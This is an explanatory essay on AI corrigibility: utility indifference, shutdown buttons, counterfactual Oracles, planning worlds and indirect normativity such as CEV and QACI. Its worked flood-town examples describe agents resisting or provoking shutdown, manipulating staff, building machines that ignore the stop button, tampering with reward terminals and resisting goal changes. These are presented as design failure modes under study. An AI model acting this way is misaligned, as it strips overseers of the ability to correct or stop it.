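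The proof has two cases. If there is a stop, u averages U(stop), so v averages U(stop) − U(stop) + U(no stop) = U(no stop). If there is no stop, v also averages U(no stop). The agent therefore expects U(no stop) whatever the probability of a stop. In the storm example, the correction −U(stop) + U(no stop) is −4 + 10 = 6.

The correction has to change with the agent's prospects. If the river falls and staying in charge becomes worth 15, the correction has to rise from 6 to 11. If it stayed at 6, being stopped would leave the agent 5 worse off, and the agent would start locking doors again.

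Armstrong recommends a quantum event because its probability stays constant. If the agent could work out in advance that a stop was certain, U(no stop) would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. The agent also can't influence a quantum measurement as it could a member of staff.

The payment makes the agent indifferent only until the event happens. After that the payment is fixed, and the agent again prefers whatever raises u, including defusing the explosives. The explosives therefore need to go off before the agent can defuse them.

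An agent that can rewrite itself might also drop the correction. Armstrong expects it to keep some corrected utility function unless it has a special reason not to, such as another agent's threat to destroy any AI that has one. He says this isn't guaranteed.

### A shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a button that people press. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their model the agent acts, then sees whether someone has pressed the button, then acts again. They want its utility function to meet at least five requirements:

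1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause a press.
4. It leads the agent to build other agents only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

The agent has two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down safely. Writing U_S is hard, since an agent operating a crane can't just let go of the load, but the setup takes it as given. If the agent switches from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button, it will resist a press if U_S is scaled too low and try to cause one if U_S is scaled too high. An agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that its programmers press it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow from ordinary expected-utility maximisation and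 don't depend on anything special about shutdown.

Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S after a press. For a first action a, it is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

By the same proof as before, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a] from action a whether or not someone presses the button. The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't affect the choice of the second. Once someone presses the button, the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

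This meets requirement 1 and, on a reasonable reading, requirement 5. It fails requirement 4 completely and, less obviously, requirements 2 and 3. All three failures occur because, until it is settled whether the button will be pressed, the agent chooses exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press it.

### Planning as if nobody will press

Suppose the wiring of the flood agent's stop button is corroding, and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects 9.9 if it makes the repair, whether or not the staff stop it, and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the button fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework (2017)* examines a simple version of the payment and finds that the agent may gain from dismantling the button if the parts have another use.

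The agent is just as careless about the machines it builds. If it were writing software for the pumps, for example, it would skip the extra work needed to make them obey the stop button.

| | Pumps obey the button | Pumps ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 4 | −1,000 |
| Correction after a press | 5.9 | 1,010 |
| Total, pressed or not | 9.9 | 10 |

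The agent builds the pumps that ignore the button, because the payment makes up for any disaster that follows a press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the trouble to the subtraction of U_S and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It adds that the aim was an agent that wants to keep its switch, which the payment cannot produce.

Soares and colleagues point out that requirements 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that only pursued its normal goal would build the disobedient pumps too, so somebody has to decide how much normal work the agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable. It shouldn't sacrifice all of it, since it might then devote all its resources to checking and rechecking the button. Carey and Everitt prove that indifference can produce a weak form of the obedience they want, but they have to assume that the agent can be cautious without sacrificing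 any normal work and that it can still obey regardless of what it did earlier.

The agent also doesn't prepare for a handover. Suppose one plan keeps 90 homes dry if the agent stays in charge, but only 10 if the staff take over halfway through. A more careful plan keeps 88 dry if the agent stays in charge and 60 if the staff take over. If the staff take over in half of all storms, the careful plan keeps an average of 74 homes dry and the first plan 50. The indifferent agent still picks the first plan, because it compares only 90 with 88.

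Requirements 2 and 3 fail because the agent can change which worlds end without a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then expects 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

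In the town, the 90-home plan keeps 95 homes dry in a mild winter and 85 in a severe one. If the agent can get the staff to stop it in every severe winter, the average for winters without a stop rises from 90 to 95. The agent therefore has a reason to behave alarmingly in severe winters, when the town needs it most. If the staff would stop it in mild winters because they can cope alone, it also has a reason to talk them out of that.

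Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, though not the one with the pumps. To remove the agent's incentive to get itself stopped in severe winters, the designer has to score the whole plan in a model where nobody presses the button, in mild and severe winters alike. Calculating only the payment by intervening on the button, instead of conditioning on it, isn't enough. The payment would then be based on the true average of 90, but an agent that got itself stopped in severe winters would still collect 95 in mild winters and 90 in severe ones, an average of 92.5.

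### Answers that nobody reads

An agent that plans as if it won't be shut down is a liability, but it can be an advantage for an agent to plan as if nobody will read its answer.

An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through its readers, and a very capable one might write an answer that tricks them into releasing it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding the Oracle only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a random device hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system later compares the answer with what actually happened and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

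For a numerical question, the reward could be minus the square of the error. Suppose the town asks how many homes will flood in the next storm, and that without a warning the number will be 30 or 50 with equal probability. An answer of 40 scores −100 either way, while an answer of 50 scores 0 or −400, which averages −200. The best answer is the average, 40. Erasures are rare, but this doesn't change the best answer, because it shrinks every answer's expected reward by the same factor.

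This removes the incentive to manipulate. A message that persuaded the staff to release the Oracle would work only if they read it, and then the reward is zero. It also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* shows this with a diagram of the actual world and a world where nobody reads the Oracle's message, in which no path leads from the actual world to the Oracle's reward.

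The answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, which is sometimes what people want to know. If the town reads "40", puts out sandbags and ends up with 10 flooded homes, the forecast was wrong about what happened but still useful, because it prompted the town to prepare. An Oracle that had to predict the actual damage might have no accurate answer to give, since the town would put out sandbags if the number were high but not if it were low.

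For other questions, leaving out a prediction's own influence is a real loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, it influenced investors and customers, so the company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 that received a prediction of 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread, but not when people read them. Even with perfect training, each published forecast would be too low by 30% of the company's undisturbed profit. To be accurate after publication, this company's forecast would have had to be 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

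The Oracle is also slow to train, because it learns only when its answer is erased. The design is limited to questions that an automatic system can score. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased.

The town must also not ask again after an erasure. If it puts the same question to a second Oracle and reads the answer, it will put out its sandbags. The first Oracle can predict this and will answer 10 instead of 40. Engineers who relaunch an agent after a failed launch create the same problem, but the town can manage it more easily because it only has to go without one forecast.

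Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer a design that limits the Oracle to a short list of safe answers and uses no counterfactual. This Oracle can answer questions about what will happen after people read its answer, but a share tip it gives could come true just because investors believe it.

### Planning in a model that is wrong on purpose

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, puts the counterfactual in the agent's model of the world rather than in its utility function. The agent learns about the real world as usual, then builds a "planning world" that differs from the real one in a way the designer chooses. It finds the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real one.

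For a stop button, the difference is that pressing it does nothing in the planning world. The real agent stops when someone presses the button, but its plans never include this, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. It also has nothing to gain from getting itself stopped in severe winters, because in the planning world it would carry on through them and the plan would score 90 whether or not anyone pressed the button.

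Holtman acknowledges that some indirect incentives remain. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it considers threatening to kill people unless they help. People in the planning world behave like real people, who would run to press the button, so the threat works better if the agent blocks the button first, even though the button does nothing in that world. If the plan succeeds in the planning world, the agent will try it in the real one. Holtman proposes having overseers watch for such moves and adding other automatic stops, including one that triggers if the agent's expected score rises suspiciously high.

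The same method protects a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function. An ordinary agent that makes 10 paperclips per step could get far more reward by typing in a new function that gives it an astronomical reward for doing nothing. In Holtman's version, the planning world keeps using the current function forever, whatever anyone types. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the signal, but it may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and leaving scrap that is easier to get nearby.

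An earlier design by Holtman used an indifference payment for this terminal and produced exactly the same behaviour. With the planning world, a designer can see from a diagram that the incentive is absent, whereas showing this for the earlier design took dense proofs. But the people in the planning world notice that their terminal doesn't work. In simulations, these people ended up attacking the agent, which also affected its behaviour in the real world.

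### Scoring both of the things people might want

The online proposal *Stop button* defines the agent's utility for each plan as the sum of the plan's scores in two imagined worlds. In one, people try to press the button, and the plan gets points if the agent then shuts down. In the other, nobody tries to press it, and the plan is scored on the agent's normal goal.

Suppose shutting down is worth 10 and the agent's flood plan is worth 9. The plan scores 10 + 9 = 19 if the control room stays open. If the agent locks the door, people can't stop it in the first world, so the plan scores 0 + 9 = 9. If the agent pressed its own button, it would lose the 9. It gains nothing by frightening or flattering the staff, because the designer has fixed what people want in both worlds.

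*Stop button* lists several problems with this. The agent would watch people obsessively for signs that they wanted to press the button, so that it could press it for them in case they tripped on the way. It would want to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions. It would have no reason to connect its other machines to the button. Taken literally, "nobody tries to press" requires the consent of all humanity.

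In the discussion of *Stop button*, a critic argued that the agent would learn in worlds where an outside force sets people's wishes, but would run in a world where their wishes respond to what it does. The agent might notice that the force was absent, conclude that its utility function didn't cover the situation, and guard the button in the meantime. The proposer replied that if people already want to press the button, it makes no difference to imagine that they do, so the real world matches one of the two worlds the agent knows.

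The reply works for an agent that actually adds up both scores for every plan, since guarding the button always lowers its total by 10. It is weaker for an agent that has only been trained in the two worlds. Such an agent may have learned to work out which world it is in and act accordingly, and the critic argued that general skills like this carry over to situations that the training never rewarded.

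The designs differ in how much control the agent has over its own counterfactual:

| Design | Counterfactual it needs | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's correction | The same history, with the chance event going the other way | No, if the event is truly random |
| Soares and colleagues' button | The average world in which nobody presses | Yes, by changing when people press |
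| Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle | What happens when nobody reads the answer | No, if the erasure is random, the marking is secure and nobody asks again |
| Holtman's planning world | A world in which the button does nothing | Not through the button, but it can plan to control the people who would press it |
| *Stop button* | A world in which people want to press and one in which they don't | Not what people want, but it can affect what else happens in both worlds |

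Erasures actually happen, so the town can check whether the Oracle's unread answers are any good. Nobody can observe what happens in Holtman's planning world or make an entire town want to press a button, so those designs depend on how accurately the agent models people.

### Doing without the payment

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* which suggest that the difficulty is not limited to any particular correction. They show that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

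One response is to give up the completeness axiom, so that the agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. If an indifferent agent values staying in charge and being stopped at 10 each, an extra 0.1 for staying in charge makes it prefer that option. An agent without a preference can remain undecided after the extra 0.1, much as someone torn between two careers isn't won over by a slightly higher salary. A designer could try to train an agent to be like this by rewarding it for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. This approach would not require an estimate of what the agent would otherwise have got.

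*Shutdown-seeking AI (2024)* instead makes shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that gained access to its own off-button would press it, so a shutdown would also be a warning sign that the agent had become capable enough to escape. Soares and colleagues object that an agent that wants people to shut it down may manipulate them into doing so. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. For the flood agent, its seriousness would depend on whether flooding a few streets was the quickest way to get the staff to press the button.

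## Whether counterfactual terms leave the future open

The designs so far take the agent's normal goal as given, which for the town was keeping homes dry. Suppose the town's next agent could do far more than run pumps, such as rebuild the riverfront behind new walls or move everybody uphill. The designer doesn't think it is her place to choose, so she gives the agent the goal "bring about what the townspeople would have chosen if nobody had launched you". She hopes this leaves the town's future up to the town.

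Like the earlier goal of protecting whichever homes the engineers would have prioritised, hers uses the baseline to fill in the details. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. A reference entry, *Indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly. The main proposals change more than the launch in their counterfactuals. They refer to what people would choose with more knowledge or more time to think, because what the town would have chosen on a particular evening in November could be a mistake.

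### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If we hand him box A, we follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. A person's decision can also differ from his volition because it conflicts with his ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

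He proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured together for longer. It would then act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards something specific than to prevent something. Where it couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open and wait.

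Yudkowsky intends all this only as a starting point, which he calls an "initial dynamic". The AI would also work out what procedure people would want for making such decisions, and could then replace the original procedure with a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. Within two days of writing the rules about agreement, he made them optional because they might make the procedure too hard to replace.

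### Asking an imagined person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes a proposal that needs only one person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, the designer writes a mathematical model of a human brain and of an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The agent's utility function is whatever function the brain comes up with. This definition is exact even though nobody can calculate the result, just like "the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰". The agent doesn't have to simulate the centuries of thought if it can guess well what the brain would conclude.

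Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, starts with a real exchange. The AI sends its user a large file of random text, which Leake calls the question. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file with an answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. From then on, its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

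For example, the first imagined question could be a request for a utility function that represents human values. The answer becomes the next question, and the same user improves on it during another imagined day. This continues until an answer begins with a set phrase that marks it as final. The real day is over before the AI begins to pursue a goal, so the AI can't persuade the user.

*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines the imagined days by separating the question from the rest of the world and replacing it with different data, which resembles an intervention on the question. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, including most of the details they consider critical.

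| Proposal | Whose choice counts | What differs from the actual world | How several answers become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's goal | The townspeople | Nobody launches the agent | The designer has yet to say |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive at the time | People are wiser and have matured together | The AI looks for strong agreement, unless people would want another method |
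| Christiano's proposal | One person | The person has centuries to think | There is only one answer |
| QACI | The user, or several users | The question file has different contents | Each answer goes into the next question |

### The argument that the designer still decides

None of these designers chooses a future directly. But there is an argument that each of them has committed the world to one anyway:

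1. The goal is a fixed function. It takes in facts, including facts about what would have happened, and returns a value for each possible future.
2. The designer fixes its settings at launch. These include the imagined scenario, how to read it, its date, whose choices count and how to combine them.
3. Different settings select different futures.
4. A capable agent with this goal will protect it from change.

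So the designer has left some facts open, but has fixed the rule that turns those facts into a future.

All these settings apply to the town's goal. If "nobody had launched you" means conditioning on the news that nobody did, the imagined town is probably too poor to build a new riverfront. If it means intervening on the switch, the town's wealth is unchanged. The designer must also specify whether the townspeople include children, people who moved away after the last flood, and people who would have been born later.

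The argument goes back at least to Yudkowsky's essay, in which he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and that programmers' choices would make huge differences whether or not the programmers liked it.

His best example concerns infants. Some readers had asked why the AI shouldn't extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give everybody their own. As far as anyone can tell from its mind alone, a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult. The plan for it to become one exists in its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated infants separately might therefore turn them into very capable minds that never became human adults. If it extrapolated everyone together, the adults' wishes would probably prevent this. The programmers' choice of how to combine preferences would therefore decide what happens to every baby alive, even if they thought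 the choice was only technical.

### Weighting two scenarios

A setting can determine the outcome. Suppose the town's designer isn't sure how long the imagined townspeople should think before they choose. In scenario A they think for a year, and in scenario B for a century.

| | Value in scenario A | Value in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the riverfront | 10 | 3 |
| Move uphill | 4 | 9 |

The designer gives A a weight of w and B a weight of 1 − w. The two futures then score

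riverfront: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

uphill: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

The riverfront wins exactly when 12w is greater than 6, which means w is greater than one half. A designer who sets w at 0.6 gets a riverfront, with scores of 7.2 and 6, and one who sets it at 0.4 gets a town on a hill. Equal weights give a tie, and the designer has to choose how to break it.

If the scenarios were a mild winter and a severe one, w would be a probability, and the agent could estimate it from weather records. The agent can't use records to determine how much weight a year of thought should get relative to a century. The designer could ask the townspeople what weight they would choose, but she would have to specify whether she meant the townspeople after a year of thought or after a century.

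She also has to put the two scenarios on the same scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the people in scenario B could just as well report their values as 6 and 18. The riverfront then scores higher only if w is above two-thirds.

The weight matters less when there is a good compromise. Suppose the town could also protect its centre and move everything else uphill, which is worth 7 in both scenarios. This plan scores highest for any w between 0.4 and about 0.57. Two designers who favour weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would rank the riverfront and the hill differently, but both would choose the compromise.

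### How much a procedure commits anyone to

The third premise is therefore a matter of degree, and it would be false if every reasonable setting led to the same future. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect some convergence. The wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everybody add up. Learning the facts also removes disagreements that rest on mistakes. Still, he allows that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standards, and says he could accept this if the result were a nice place to live.

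A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* gives a reason to expect less convergence. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on what earns them status there. Some people may even want to freeze their views so that further reflection can't change them. If views do depend this much on surroundings, whoever designs the environment where imagined people reflect has a lot of influence over their conclusions. Nobody has watched people reflect for centuries, so we can't check who is right, and a designer would be unwise to count on convergence.

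Even without convergence, committing to a procedure may be a smaller imposition than committing to an outcome. Yudkowsky tries to measure the imposition. If programmers reject the first result of their procedure and try another version, they are picking an outcome they like. He would allow about three tries, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits. These figures understate the influence because they count only the choice among finished versions. If all three versions ignore everybody outside the town, the designer exerted far more than 1.6 bits of influence before the first try.

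His other test asks what advice you would give your worst enemies if they were building such a system and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. You couldn't persuade them to adopt your values, but they might agree to distrust their present opinions, work out what they would think if they knew more, and include the whole world in the calculation. They would give you the same advice. A procedure that passes this test has an advantage over any list of outcomes, because it gives people less reason to fight over who builds the system.

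One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, a libertarian, objected that a majority of extrapolated people could coerce the rest. Yudkowsky replied that a procedure with individual rights built in would impose libertarianism on humanity. He admitted that a collective procedure also takes a side, and that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design one that allows coercion. He defended the choice on the grounds that a collective procedure can later transfer power to individuals, while an individual one could never return it to the collective.

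### Rules for changing the rules

That defence depends on the designer's settings being temporary. If people can change them later, the second premise matters less, because a setting that lasts only a week does little to determine the future.

The rule for making changes is itself a setting, though. Suppose the initial procedure requires 60% support for any change, including a change to the 60%. If only 55% of people want to decide by simple majority, the 60% rule stays. Yudkowsky worried that a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to abolish if people had to compromise on abolishing it. He wanted the starting procedure to include as few irreversible steps as possible.

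A designer who follows this advice still fixes who takes part in the first decision and how much support it needs. After that, the participants could replace everything. The commitment argument still holds for her, but she has committed the world to very little, much like someone who writes a constitution that is easy to amend.

It also matters whether the people making the changes are real. In Yudkowsky's proposal, extrapolated people make the first changes. Real people who disagree with the AI have no vote at that stage, and he speculated that the AI might appropriately respond to their objections with silence. He considered letting one real person, a "Last Judge", see the predicted outcome and have a single chance to stop the AI before it started. He was unsure even about that, because a judge from 1800 who saw America in 2000 would have been horrified and might have vetoed a future that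 included interracial marriage.

The designer of the town's agent could let real residents vote on w, but then the agent would have a stake in the result. With w at 0.6, its best option is a riverfront worth 7.2. If the residents set w to 1, the same riverfront is worth 10. An agent that scores each future with the weight in force at the time would therefore campaign for w = 1, unless the designer added something like the utility bonus that made the flood agent indifferent to its stop button.

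If the designer instead fixes w at 0.6 forever, the agent has the opposite incentive. Suppose that in thirty years the residents want w to be 0.4, so that the town will move uphill. Agreeing would lower the agent's score, by its own weights, from 7.2 to 6, so it will refuse if it can.

### Whether agents need fixed goals

The refusal is an instance of the fourth premise. In the usual argument for that premise, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. An agent that uses its current goal to evaluate a change of goal will nearly always refuse the change too.

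In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects a capable AI to have a single final goal that nothing else in the system could ever change. Humans achieved far more than other apes without this structure, and often welcome changes in what they care about. In a follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), nostalgebraist called agents with this structure "wrapper-minds".

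One reply is that shifting goals tend to settle. If Alice turned into a werewolf at every full moon, human Alice and werewolf Alice would want different things, and each would waste effort undoing the other's work. Once human Alice was capable enough, she would chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two would agree on a lasting compromise. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* similarly argues that each correction to an agent during training tends to make the next one smaller, which pushes the agent towards one fixed goal.

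Another answer to nostalgebraist's question describes values as a spread of tendencies that vary with the situation and keep changing. Someone with ordinary values about stealing and kindness may be unable to use them to decide which charity to support. She might try out utilitarianism, notice that it requires things she finds appalling, and keep a modified version. Her old values helped her choose the new one, so they gave her no reason to resist it. However, the person who gave this answer also expects sufficiently intelligent parts of a mind to agree on a joint policy. The whole mind would then behave as if it had a single utility function.

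Another answer is that an agent can learn what people want. Such an agent is unsure of its utility function and updates its estimate as it watches people. Before fetching coffee, it might investigate because it sees a small chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that fetching the coffee would be a disaster. This is a good reason to want uncertain agents, but it doesn't refute the premise, because the agent's definition of success, "whatever people want", stays fixed while its estimates change. The town's designer has already written a goal of this kind.

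The same dispute arose in an older exchange about value drift. Vladimir Nesov had argued that we should keep our values from drifting, or our descendants will waste most of the future by our present standards. red75 (2010), in *What does it mean to optimize future*, replied that optimising the future needn't mean maximising a fixed function that we know in advance. A utility function alone doesn't determine what an agent does, which also depends on how the agent searches. Suppose a sandbag wall is worth 2 this year, while laying foundations is worth nothing now but leads to a wall worth 10 next year. An agent that always takes the best next step stacks sandbags, and one that looks ahead lays foundations, though both have the same utility function.

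This adds another setting to the designer's list. A commenter pointed out that Nesov's argument uses our present values to judge both the future in which they persist and the future in which they drift, so it never compares two sets of values. That is correct, but the argument gives no reason to someone who wants later people to judge by their own values.

If the critics are right that a capable agent can have goals that change, the commitment argument loses its last premise. But the future would then be open because the agent's goals can change, not because they refer to a counterfactual. The designer would also have no assurance that the goal would change in the direction later townspeople wanted.

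### Declining to launch

A designer who finds all this too presumptuous could leave the agent switched off, but that would also shape the future. The next flood may drive families out of the valley, and a neighbouring town may launch its own agent with a less careful goal. Anyone who could have acted can be accused of having decided something, so that accusation alone can't show that she should have left the agent off.

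The two choices still differ, because she can usually launch the agent after waiting a year but may never be able to switch off an agent that protects its goal. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction when he lets programmers halt a running system but forbids them from steering it. He argues that until the last moment they can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before, which is true only if the danger isn't growing while they wait.

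### Three meanings of "open"

Part of the disagreement is about what "open" means. A future can be unknown to the designer, undetermined by the agent's goal, or revisable by people who live later. A design can leave the future open in any one of these senses without the others.

Counterfactual terms easily make the future unknown. The designer doesn't know what the townspeople would have chosen, so she can't tell whether she will get a riverfront. This has some value, because she can't rig a result she can't predict, and she has less to fight over with her rivals. But tying the town's future to a sealed lottery ticket would leave her just as ignorant, and it would give the townspeople no more say than if she had picked the riverfront herself.

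A goal leaves the future undetermined when it ranks several futures equally or requires the agent to stay out of the choice. Counterfactual terms alone do neither. With w at 0.6, the agent strictly prefers the riverfront, even if the designer knew little about this when she wrote the goal. To keep the agent out of the choice, she needs to add a rule, such as acting only on rankings that both scenarios share. Scenarios A and B rank the riverfront and the hill differently, so the agent does nothing about either. If both scenarios ranked abandoning the valley last, the agent could still prevent that.

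This is close to Yudkowsky's original rules, and the rule about agreement is what keeps the choice open. A designer could get a similar result with a standard utility that penalised abandoning the valley and ignored everything else. Staying out also favours whatever happens by default. The town is already by the river, so it will probably stay there if the agent does nothing.

Whether later people can revise the future is a harder question, because no one can change what would have happened. If the goal refers to what the townspeople would have chosen had the launch failed last November, nothing the residents do in thirty years will change the answer. This is an advantage in Leake's proposal, because the user's day is in the past and the AI can't manipulate it. Leake also considers it desirable that this locks in the user's values. But for the same reason, the user's grandchildren can't change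 the answer either.

One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal suggested that if an AI needs to know what people will want in a thousand years, it should wait a thousand years and ask. The AI's goal would then depend on what people actually decide, so people could revise the goal. The AI would also have a reason to influence their answer, as with the vote on w.

A compromise is to move the start of the counterfactual forward each year, so that the agent works out what the residents would choose if it made no attempt to persuade them that year. Births, arguments and changes of heart would all count. The agent couldn't gain from a last-minute campaign, but it could still gain from a slow one. If it has run the schools for thirty years, it has shaped the residents whose choice it predicts, and a counterfactual that starts this year includes that influence. Starting it at the agent's launch would exclude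 that influence, but also everything the residents have learned since.

A counterfactual term can protect a future decision from some kinds of interference, but it can't give future people the power to make that decision. That power has to come from a part of the goal that depends on what they actually do, or from people keeping control of the agent. Yudkowsky seems to have eventually wanted something like this, since he expected humanity to move to direct voting once people's actual decisions matched what they would want on reflection.

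### Fingerprints and options

Nate Soares, one of the researchers behind the shutdown-button analysis, defends a version of the designer's hope that withstands most of these objections. He thinks a small group may have to use a powerful AI to stop anyone from destroying the world, but should avoid imposing its own values on the future. Once the emergency is over, the group should hand the larger questions to some process that allows for moral growth, and it should make no lasting decisions in a hurry. He compares locking in today's values to the Romans locking in theirs.

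Soares claims that a group of people can end the emergency and choose the process that follows without settling what a good future contains. The group would have influence, since ending the emergency would be one of the most consequential acts in history and somebody would have to choose that process. Soares doesn't deny this, so it doesn't refute his claim. He even expects that if the group does the job well, it won't matter who is in it, because different groups would reach the same result.

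That last expectation depends on the convergence, which nobody has been able to test. He is also optimistic because the researchers he knows already want to avoid leaving their own mark on the future, but this is weaker evidence about whoever ends up in charge than about those researchers. The advice not to rush is stronger, because it works even if they are wrong about everything else.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reaches a similar view without starting from an emergency. He argues that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, so committing to one vision of the future now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia would plausibly have a very low risk of catastrophe, allow many moral views, keep many futures available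 and use careful procedures for major decisions.

MacAskill lists several ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy after the arrival of very capable AI, making explicitly temporary commitments, governing activity in space and slowing the most rapid phase of AI progress. These measures concern who holds power and for how long, and they aim to leave a future that later people can revise. None of them requires working out what would have happened otherwise. In the town, a temporary commitment might be a mandate that lapses after five winters unless the council renews it. The agent's goal would have to allow for the deadline, or the agent would resist it just as it would resist a change to w.

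Viatopia isn't neutral either. Someone who believes that a single doctrine should govern everybody will correctly see "room for many moral views" as a decision against them. But viatopia is compatible with many more futures than their alternative, which is the comparison MacAskill needs.

Openness also has a drawback that its defenders don't always mention. One reader who worries a great deal about suffering replied to Soares that preserving the future's freedom also preserves the possibility of torture. The option that frightened him most was a button that would end suffering but lock in his own opinions about everything else.

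Yudkowsky faced the same choice when he considered writing a bill of rights into his procedure. He conceded that, without one, a selfish majority might let anybody with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He still left it out because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guessed that the extrapolated people would add a bill of rights themselves, perhaps one that would bind their successors forever, and otherwise relied on the Last Judge to veto the result.
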